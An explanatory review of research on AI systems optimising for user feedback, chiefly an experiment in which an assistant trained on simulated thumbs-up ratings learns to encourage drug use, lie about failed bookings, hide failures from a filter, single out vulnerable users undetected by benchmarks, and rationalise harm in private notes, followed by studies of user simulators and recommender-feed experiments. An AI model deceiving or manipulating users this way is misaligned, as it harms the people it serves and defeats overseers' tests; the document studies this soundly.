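### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs comparisons between answers, but a user who presses a thumbs-up button has usually seen only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on single answers labelled good or bad. It makes answers like the good ones more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely.

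The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers ran KTO once on these examples, then started the next round with the updated assistant. They had tried asking the simulated users for an occasional thumbs up or down, but the models playing them followed that instruction badly.

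Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the user in three of the four settings. GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth, where Llama wasn't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 opening situations, which covered 28 sub-environments such as gambling, smoking and hotel reservations. No situation appeared twice in the same run, so the assistant could not memorise what had worked with a particular user.

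### What the assistant learned in each setting

| Setting | The simulated user | What the assistant learned | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it | 2.91 | 8.28 |
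| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | Asks a question that hints at her own views | To agree, however extreme the views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The ratings measure approval, not harm. Before training, the assistant behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. This surprised the researchers because KTO in this form cannot search for better strategies. It only reinforces replies the assistant happens to produce, and a safety-trained assistant rarely produces terrible ones. Small differences between harmless replies were apparently enough to start the shift toward harmful ones.

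In one therapy conversation, a chef who had stopped using heroin after an overdose asked about taking a little before a food critic's visit. The trained assistant called it a great idea. In another, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicines from work to pay for tickets. The assistant praised the plan and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed.

In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The error message often came with an instruction not to give the user false information. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned not to admit it. Instead, it sometimes said the booking had succeeded, sometimes questioned whether the trip was a good idea, and sometimes kept asking for details as though nothing had happened.

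The advice setting comes closest to the influence described in the theory sections, because the assistant's reply changes the user's later situation and, through it, the later reward. One user, an organ transplant patient, wondered about skipping a dose of an anti-rejection drug. A separate model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the assistant's reply. The researchers gave every user who went ahead a pleasant experience, and these users then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users took the harmful action.

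In the other settings, the assistant mostly exploited reactions that users already had. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in someone's values. Their conversations lasted at most two turns, which leaves little time to change someone and then benefit from the change, as in Bob's case. The results are more like the clickbait example, where a horizon of one step was enough to do harm. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the assistant was not significantly more harmful than with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

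Some of the learned behaviour carried over to settings the assistant had never trained in. After training only on advice, it lied consistently about bookings, and its mean rating there rose from 2.91 to 7.68. Training on bookings did not raise its rating in therapy talk, where it scored 3.87, slightly below the untrained assistant. The 2024 preprint by Williams and colleagues reports the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma-2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. A simpler training method that used only the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

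### How the assistant singled out vulnerable users

In all these runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is least plausible in therapy conversations, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth than have someone approve of a habit they want to give up. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whom the preprint also calls vulnerable, gave high ratings when the assistant validated what they wanted to do. The others preferred replies that were compassionate but set boundaries, as Carroll describes them in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work.

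The assistant received a short profile of each user, much like the memory that some chatbots keep. The profiles of vulnerable users included traits such as believing the chatbot's advice is infallible. The other profiles described people who were independent or open to feedback.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to give them harmful replies while treating everyone else appropriately. One example in the paper has two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. Both versions send the same message and differ only in their character traits. The assistant told the independent Mateo that it took courage to acknowledge the harm, and offered to look for the causes of his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should yell at them more often.

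The earlier test for intent was whether behaviour adapts to changed circumstances. The assistant passes in the sense that its behaviour depends on who can be exploited, but this doesn't show whether it plans anything.

Someone looking at average ratings would probably miss the problem. With 2% vulnerable users in training, the assistant's mean rating rose from 6.79 to 7.14 among ordinary users and from 4.30 to 6.50 among vulnerable ones. The weighted overall average rose from 6.74 to 7.13. Only about a ninth of that gain came from vulnerable users, and the rest came from ordinary users, whom the assistant had started to serve slightly better. The problem would be much easier to notice in an assistant trained only on vulnerable users, which scored just 1.42 with ordinary ones.

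The word "gullible" in a profile might seem to give the game away, so the researchers tried other signals, this time with half of the users vulnerable:

- When the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target them faster than when the profiles described gullibility. A description of someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.
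- With no profile but fairly clear differences in the opening messages, it also learned faster.
- When the differences were subtle, it struggled in one-turn conversations and did better with a second turn, because it could see how the user responded.
- With identical openings it had only the user's response to go on. About 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, and so were about 20% of those with the others.

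The mistakes in the last case matter, because ordinary users were harmed as well. They also show that targeting depends on how well the assistant can tell people apart, and the published ratings allow a rough estimate of how certain it has to be. Compared with the untrained assistant, the one trained only on vulnerable users gains 4.31 points with a vulnerable user and loses 5.37 with an ordinary one. If p is the probability that the user is vulnerable, harmful behaviour brings more reward on average when

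$$4.31\,p > 5.37\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.55$$

A slight hint is enough to pass that threshold if half of all users are vulnerable, but if only 2% are, the hint has to be about 60 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. Profiles written for the purpose provide a hint that strong. Real conversation histories, especially long ones, might too, but the follow-up experiments with weaker hints don't test this because half of their users were vulnerable.

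*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, argues that the number of vulnerable users in the data matters more than their share, since a language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. This is a good reason to think a large service would collect enough examples to learn from, but ambiguous users would be no easier to classify.

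### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training, hoping the assistant would stop trying harmful replies. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

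The other was to have GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers gave it a general instruction to look for harm, then a longer list of principles, then a five-point scale on which it vetoed anything above 2. They also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do, and combining that with the five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining two that each helped did not reliably help more than either alone.

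Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that were left. If a slightly too indulgent reply always gets a higher reward than a sensible one, training pushes the assistant towards indulgence, and it can go well past anything in the examples. By the end, the filter was vetoing nearly all of the therapy conversations. The researchers conclude in their post that removing every harmful example may not be enough. The remaining examples must also not favour replies that are slightly worse than others, which is much harder to check.

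A filter that catches harmful conversations can still be useful after training, by blocking replies before the user sees them. In these two settings, it would have stopped most of the harm, but the company would be running an assistant that constantly produces replies the filter has to block.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect the harm. For bookings, the researchers had specified in the filter's instructions that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The filter stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from booking. When a user wanted a film festival pass and mentioned a worry about subtitles, the assistant did not disclose that the system had failed. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

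This is the clearest case of a remedy backfiring, because a customer with a false confirmation will find out when she arrives, whereas one who has been talked out of going may never learn that anything went wrong. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, since users still reward the assistant for hiding failures and each new detector only changes how it hides them. An audience member asked whether a model could identify vulnerable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the assistant sometimes named the traits that made a user easy to exploit in its written reasoning, but hadn't worked out an answer.

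### Why standard tests missed the change

Developers normally test a model before release, so the researchers ran their trained assistants through three public benchmarks, on which lower scores are better. Two measure sycophancy. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when a user hints at the answer. The other measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when a user says whether she likes or wrote it. The third benchmark asks for 25 completions of each of 400 unfinished sentences, and measures how often at least one of the 25 is toxic.

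| Assistant | Sycophancy about answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

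In the test results, the assistant that targeted 2% of users looks the same as the original. The one trained with safety data looks much better than the original but still encouraged harmful habits, so its results could give a developer false confidence.

The benchmark questions never trigger the targeted assistant's behaviour because they contain nothing that marks the user as vulnerable. Williams and colleagues compare this to a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but this one arose from ordinary personalisation. A reader of the blog post suggested adding the vulnerable users' traits to the benchmark questions. The researchers guessed that scores would then get much worse, but a tester would need to know which traits to add.

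That can't explain the results for bookings, where every user was exploitable. More likely, the benchmarks measure something else, since an assistant can be steady on quiz questions and still lie about a failed reservation. Tests on conversations like those used in training would reveal more, and a model judge did recognise the overt harm in therapy conversations. Usually only the developer has the training conversations, so outside testers can't run this check.

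The researchers asked a trained assistant to write private notes before each reply, which it had never done in training. In some notes it openly planned to exploit a user's weakness. Much more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the assistant had information that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user painfully. It recommended the drug anyway and wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*. A monitor that looks for a stated intention to deceive would miss most of these cases. The researchers needed a very insistent prompt to get more than vague notes, and they caution that such notes may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

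### Users scripted to be exploitable

The researchers built much of this outcome into their simulation. They instructed the vulnerable users to reward validation, made the booking tool fail every time, and gave harmful actions pleasant outcomes. An assistant trained on those users' ratings then learned to do what was rated highly. On this view, the experiment is better evidence of how the simulation was written than of how people behave.

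Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They say their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and that only experiments in real use could establish how often it does. Their main answer is the 2% result. If a small minority of users is enough for manipulation to emerge, the simulated feedback only has to resemble that of some real people. They give several reasons to expect this: people like to hear that they are right, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, they can't see everything the assistant did, and a few want harmful output.

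The third reason is the most convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to be gullible. A sensible person has no reason to doubt a cheerful confirmation, and she has already given her rating by the time she reaches the restaurant. There is similar evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect a model's own users to be easier to exploit than such evaluators, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator.

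The answer works less well for therapy talk, where the minority has to be recognisable and reward harmful replies consistently. By the estimate above, that takes a very strong signal. The simulated feedback was also unusually clean. Every conversation received a precise rating, and the highest- and lowest-rated ones got the thumbs up and thumbs down. Real users mostly don't press either button, and those who do may be reacting to the speed of the reply or something else. A large service could collect enough feedback to make up for the noise, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would need.

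Another weakness, which the researchers didn't script, is that the assistant and the user were copies of the same model in most settings. The assistant may partly have learned what Llama-3 responds well to when simulating a person. One setting used GPT-4o-mini as the user, which makes this less worrying, but that was still a language model simulating a person.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

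Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well language models imitate users. They used τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on customer service for an airline and a shop, normally with a language model playing the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, and compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

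They combined six scores into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: style of communication, how the user gives information, how she asks for or gives clarification, and how she reacts when things go wrong. Each of these averages several measurements. If M is the simulator's value for one measurement, such as the share of polite turns, and H is the value for people, the match is

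$$\text{match} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's turns, which gives a match score of about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings the two groups gave the agent. The index is the plain average of all six scores.

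| Score | Another group of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

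DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in Williams and colleagues' advice setting, scored 72.1. Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability poorly predicted its realism as a simulator. Training models specifically to imitate users didn't solve the problem either. The study included four such models, and the best scored 67.2. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes slipped out of the user role and introduced itself as the customer service agent.

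The simulators were mostly too easy to deal with. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. A real customer might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one opened with a full name, email address and order number. Real customers also complained and accused the agent more, where simulated ones politely tried another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Its success rate was lower with the four specialised models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to realism.

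The simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the overall score by 18%, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

An automatic check of the result can't replace these ratings. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that got 0, and judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that got 1. Some of this disagreement may come from errors that later audits found in the benchmark's tasks. A request that the agent rightly refuses under company policy is also hard to classify as a success or a failure.

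It is hard to make a simulator more realistic by prompting it. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to check whether the conclusions hold.

The human data in the comparison also has limits. The participants were paid to act out a customer's problem and had not really lost a suitcase or needed a refund. They were mostly English speakers in the United States. The measures of behaviour rely largely on counting words and patterns, so an irritated remark about the weather can be counted as a reaction to the agent's mistake. The ranking of simulators changed little when the researchers replaced GPT-5.2 with another agent, but airline and shop enquiries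 are very different from a conversation about addiction.

### What a realistic simulator would need for studying influence

These findings affect Williams and colleagues' experiment less directly than they might seem to. Generous ratings alone would not change what the assistant learned, because the thumbs went to the highest- and lowest-rated conversations in each round, and adding two points to every rating leaves their order the same. For this training, a simulated user needs only to rank the replies in the same order as a person would. The rating score in the User-Sim Index measures the distance between simulated and human ratings, so it can be low even if the order is right.

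The index also describes users on average. A simulator could match people's overall rate of politeness by making every customer equally polite. That may be good enough for estimating how often a booking agent succeeds, but it is a poor guide to targeting, which depends on how a rare kind of person reacts. A simulator with an index of 90 could represent 98% of users very well and be wrong about the 2% who would reward bad advice.

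Neither study follows a user over time. Zhou and colleagues compared single conversations, and they list longer interactions among the things still to be tested. In the training experiments, each user was simulated for only one or two turns. The chef never came back a month later, either angry after a relapse and giving the assistant a thumbs down, or more dependent on it and readier to approve of whatever it suggested. Either outcome would change which behavior the training rewards, and nothing in the simulation determines which is more likely.

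Simulations of Last.fm listeners showed that a model can fit people's current tastes and still mispredict how those tastes will change. Language models add another difficulty because they tend to be agreeable, and may accept an argument that would not persuade a person or drop a habit that a person would keep for years. To check for this, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two assistants for several weeks and record how their opinions, habits and ratings changed. They could then give simulators the records from the first week and have them simulate the remaining weeks with each assistant. A simulator suitable for studying influence would have to reproduce both how people talked at the start and the difference between the two groups at the end.

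## Field experiments on feeds and recommendations

Companies can run A/B tests of feeds on real people, but the published tests of feeds trained by reinforcement learning mainly report whether people watched more. Experiments by Google on its search advertisements, and by researchers on X and Facebook, give better evidence on whether a feed changes its users. Those experiments did not compare training methods, though, so the two kinds of evidence have to be considered together.

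### Live tests of reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested a replacement for YouTube's homepage recommender. The existing system ranked videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement but kept the same inputs and network structure, so the main difference between the two systems was the objective.

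A homepage shows a whole set of videos, called a *slate*, and scoring every possible slate is impractical. Even choosing 3 videos out of 20 gives 1,140 slates, and YouTube had around a hundred million videos. The researchers' method, SlateQ, assumes that a person picks at most one video from the slate and that only the chosen video affects what happens next. The value of slate A to a person in state s is then

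$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\, \bar{Q}(s, i)$$

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that she picks video i, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value of that video if she does. The system therefore has to learn values only for single videos. For each video that someone clicked, the training target was the engagement it brought plus the discounted value that the model predicted for the person's next visit.

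Visits can be minutes or days apart, so the researchers discounted rewards by elapsed time. A reward at time t₂ counts γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) times as much as one at time t₁, where c sets the time scale. They also capped each person's history at N days but did not publish N. They tested the new system live on a small fraction of users for three weeks. Throughout the test, these users' sessions had significantly more engagement time than the control group's.

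In the paper's simulations, the longer horizon also led the recommender to choose higher-quality items, because the simulated users stayed longer after seeing them. The paper reports no comparable measure of quality for the live test on YouTube, so it is unclear whether the increase in engagement there came from better videos.

YouTube has since put reinforcement learning into regular use. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that launched on the page where people watch videos and later on the homepage and in Shorts, the short-video feed. It assumes that people look down a list and, at each video, click, move on or leave the list. The best order then ranks each video by

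$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \text{lift}$$

The *lift* is the extra future reward the system predicts if the person clicks the video rather than leaving the list. For example, a video with a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of making her leave and a lift of 5 scores 4. A video with a 30% chance of each and a lift of 7 scores 3.5, so the system ranks it lower. The first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding this model of how people read a list raised it by a further 0.66%. The tests lasted on the order of weeks.

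In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) at Pinterest trained a policy in a simulator to avoid exploring on real users. They simulated users with an existing model that predicted whether someone would watch, save or hide a video, or leave. The reward was the predicted probability of a save. They then ran a live test on 40 million users, comparing the trained policy with one that always chose the video most likely to be saved immediately.

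| Change compared with the myopic policy | In the simulator | In the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of each change but not its size. It overestimated the gain in saves, the behaviour the policy was trained to increase, and underestimated the gains in viewing.

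"Long-term" means something different in each of these papers. In RecoMind, it means the rest of one session. With γ at 0.75, the rule of thumb gives a horizon of only about four videos, so the policy has little to gain from changing someone's tastes over months. YouTube's newer system learns from the past few days of activity, and SlateQ's horizon was at most N days.

These tests also can't show whether people watched more because they liked the videos more or because they had formed a stronger habit. Ten seconds of viewing is weak evidence of satisfaction. YouTube's satisfaction measure is closer to what users care about, but it scores individual watches, not whether users are happy with how their viewing has changed.

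### How Google measured changes in its users

An experiment can separate the effect of a new system from the changes it has caused in people. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ stood for the reward from running policy π among people who are used to policy π′. If A is the old policy and B the new one, then an A/B test that runs until people have fully adjusted measures

$$V^{B}_{B} - V^{A}_{A} = \underbrace{(V^{B}_{A} - V^{A}_{A})}_{\text{immediate effect}} + \underbrace{(V^{B}_{B} - V^{B}_{A})}_{\text{effect of changed users}}$$

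In the made-up app whose retraining never moves it away from heated clips, switching to calm clips eventually raises viewing from 4 minutes per clip to 6. The immediate effect is a loss of 1 minute, because people used to heated clips watch calm ones for only 3 minutes. The change in users then adds 3 minutes. An ordinary A/B test measures only the sum of the two effects at a given moment.

Google's search advertising team found a way to measure the second part. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe studies of *ads blindness*, in which people become less inclined to click on advertisements after seeing poor ones. The opposite, which they call *sightedness*, can also happen. Both effects are small and slow, so seasonal changes or unrelated updates to the system can easily hide them.

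Their first design gives one group of users the new system for several months while another keeps the old one, then adds a *post-period* in which both groups get the same system. Any difference that remains must come from what the two groups experienced before. In the video app, if everyone were put back on heated clips, the people who had got used to calm clips would watch for 5 minutes and the others for 4.

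The drawback is that the result arrives only when the experiment is over. The team's second design gives the new system to a different random set of users each day, drawn from a large pool that otherwise gets the old system, so their habits still come from the old one. The researchers compare them with people who have had the new system all along, which measures the effect of users' changed habits while those habits are still changing. In the app, this comparison would eventually give 6 minutes against 3, a difference of 3 minutes, while the first design would give a difference of 1 minute. The two designs can give different answers because the effect of a changed habit depends on what people see when the researchers measure it.

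Hohnhold and colleagues used the second design to test ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. They found that people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, following roughly exponential curves with the same rate of learning. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, KDD 2015) reports that the main cause was the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked before, including the pages those advertisements led to. As a result of this work, Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

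The studies followed *cookies*, small files that identify a browser, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this bias would not explain why the quality of the advertisements predicted the size of the effect. They also ran checks in which no effect should appear, and others in which a stronger treatment should produce a larger effect. However, they measured whole groups, so they can't show which individuals changed.

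Google had a financial reason to correct this problem, since people who ignore advertisements bring in less money. A company that runs a feed could have the opposite incentive, because a stronger habit means more viewing. The same experimental design would detect the habit, but the company would count it as a benefit, and someone would still have to ask whether users wanted it.

Other companies have run long studies of this kind. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how members' behaviour develops under different amounts of advertising. Facebook withholds the changes tested in its thousands of A/B tests from a *holdout group*, so that it can measure their combined effect over a longer time. Collis used this group for a nine-year study of advertising, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Withholding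 changes to a feed's ranking from a group of users could reveal effects too slow for any single test to detect, provided that the company measured more than clicks.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X, formerly Twitter, offers users two feeds. One shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The other, which is the default, uses an algorithm to reorder those posts and add posts from accounts they don't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active users in the United States to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They didn't need the company's help, because any user could switch feeds.

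The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 of them completed the surveys before and after. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

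| Measure | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Difference in points | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (p = 0.024) | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 (p = 0.230) |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (p = 0.023) | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 (p = 0.400) |
| Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (p = 0.022) | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 (p = 0.452) |
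| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (p = 0.009) | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 (p = 0.612) |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (p = 0.025) | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 (p = 0.855) |

The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The figures in that row are average shares of those priorities. The Trump question was about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine.

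Switching the algorithm on changed all five measures, while switching it off had no detectable effect on any of them. On the political questions, people who switched in either direction ended up close to those who had used the algorithm all along, and only those who stayed on the chronological feed differed. We should expect this pattern if the algorithm's effect lasts after it is switched off. But people chose their original feed themselves, so comparisons between the left and right halves of the table aren't randomised.

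Most of the p-values for switching on are between 0.02 and 0.03, which would not be very convincing on their own in a survey with many questions. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21, p = 0.004). A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

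A significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another don't by themselves prove that the two effects differ. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. On the combined index they add up to 0.14 standard deviations, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result for the Trump question alone is less clear, since its two effects add up to 4.5 points with a standard error of about 2.7.

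Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The estimated effect of switching it on was −0.004 standard deviations for these outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are more rigid than opinions about current events. When the sample is split by party, Republicans and independents appear to have shifted their views while Democrats barely did, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

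Some participants didn't stay on the feed they were assigned. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time, and the researchers observed 89% compliance among people who installed a browser extension. The comparisons count everyone in their assigned group, whichever feed they used, so they probably understate the effect on those who complied. People who had to change their setting were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), but the results held up when the researchers calculated how much this could have distorted them.

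### Following accounts that the algorithm promotes

The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. From the chronological to the algorithmic feed, the share of conservative posts increased from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share from political activists increased from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share from news organisations decreased from 26.7% to 11.3%.

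Some people then followed accounts they had found this way. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Follows of liberal accounts showed no similar rise. Following an account also changes the chronological feed, which consists of posts from accounts the user follows.

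Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had never switched (p = 0.006). The groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. Part of the algorithm's influence would therefore remain in the lists of accounts these people follow, even if they turned it off. The estimates are imprecise because they rely on the extension, which only 599 people ran at the end.

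The people who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts. Their feeds showed more posts from news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but about the same share of conservative posts. This fits the proposed mechanism, because these people still saw posts from many of the accounts they had presumably found through the algorithm.

The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, so there was no equivalent of Google's post-period. The researchers infer that the changes in opinion would last because switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions, switching it off for other people didn't move theirs back, and users keep following the accounts they have followed. A direct test would return the group that switched on to the chronological feed and survey them some months later.

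People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm. On average, they were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Weighting the two groups to match on these characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry. But unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control, could lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react more strongly to it, and Gauthier and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

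The experiment also provides no evidence that reinforcement learning drove X's ranking, because it compared one complete ranking system with a chronological list. A myopic click predictor, a policy with a longer horizon or hand-written rules could all produce the same results. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the political shift is a by-product of promoting engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at that time. If he is right, X changed people's opinions without having an incentive to do so.

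An influence incentive exists only if the changed opinions bring the system more reward, and nobody measured whether people with more conservative views later used X more. The SlateQ test changed the horizon and the X experiment surveyed opinions, but neither did both. An experiment could do both by assigning people to two feeds that differ only in horizon, surveying them, and then giving everyone the same feed to see which differences last.

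### Why the Meta experiments could find no effect

Meta worked with academics on a similar experiment during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

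The experiment measured only the effect of removing the algorithms, so it doesn't show that they had no political effect. Participants in both groups had already used the algorithmic feeds. If those feeds had influenced which pages they followed or what they believed, that influence would be present in both groups at the start, and a chronological feed wouldn't necessarily reverse it. The comparison could then show no difference even if the earlier effect had been large. Similarly, withdrawing a chatbot that people have come to rely on might not reverse its earlier influence on them.

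The null result is equally compatible with Facebook's algorithm never having had such an effect. The X experiment makes a lasting effect more plausible, since it found an effect from switching the algorithm on but none from switching it off. But that experiment took place on another platform, three years later, under an owner with different priorities. Nobody has tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users.

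Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes both the algorithm and the accounts people follow, so any lasting effect that works through those accounts should weaken. But it also removes everything else on Facebook, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

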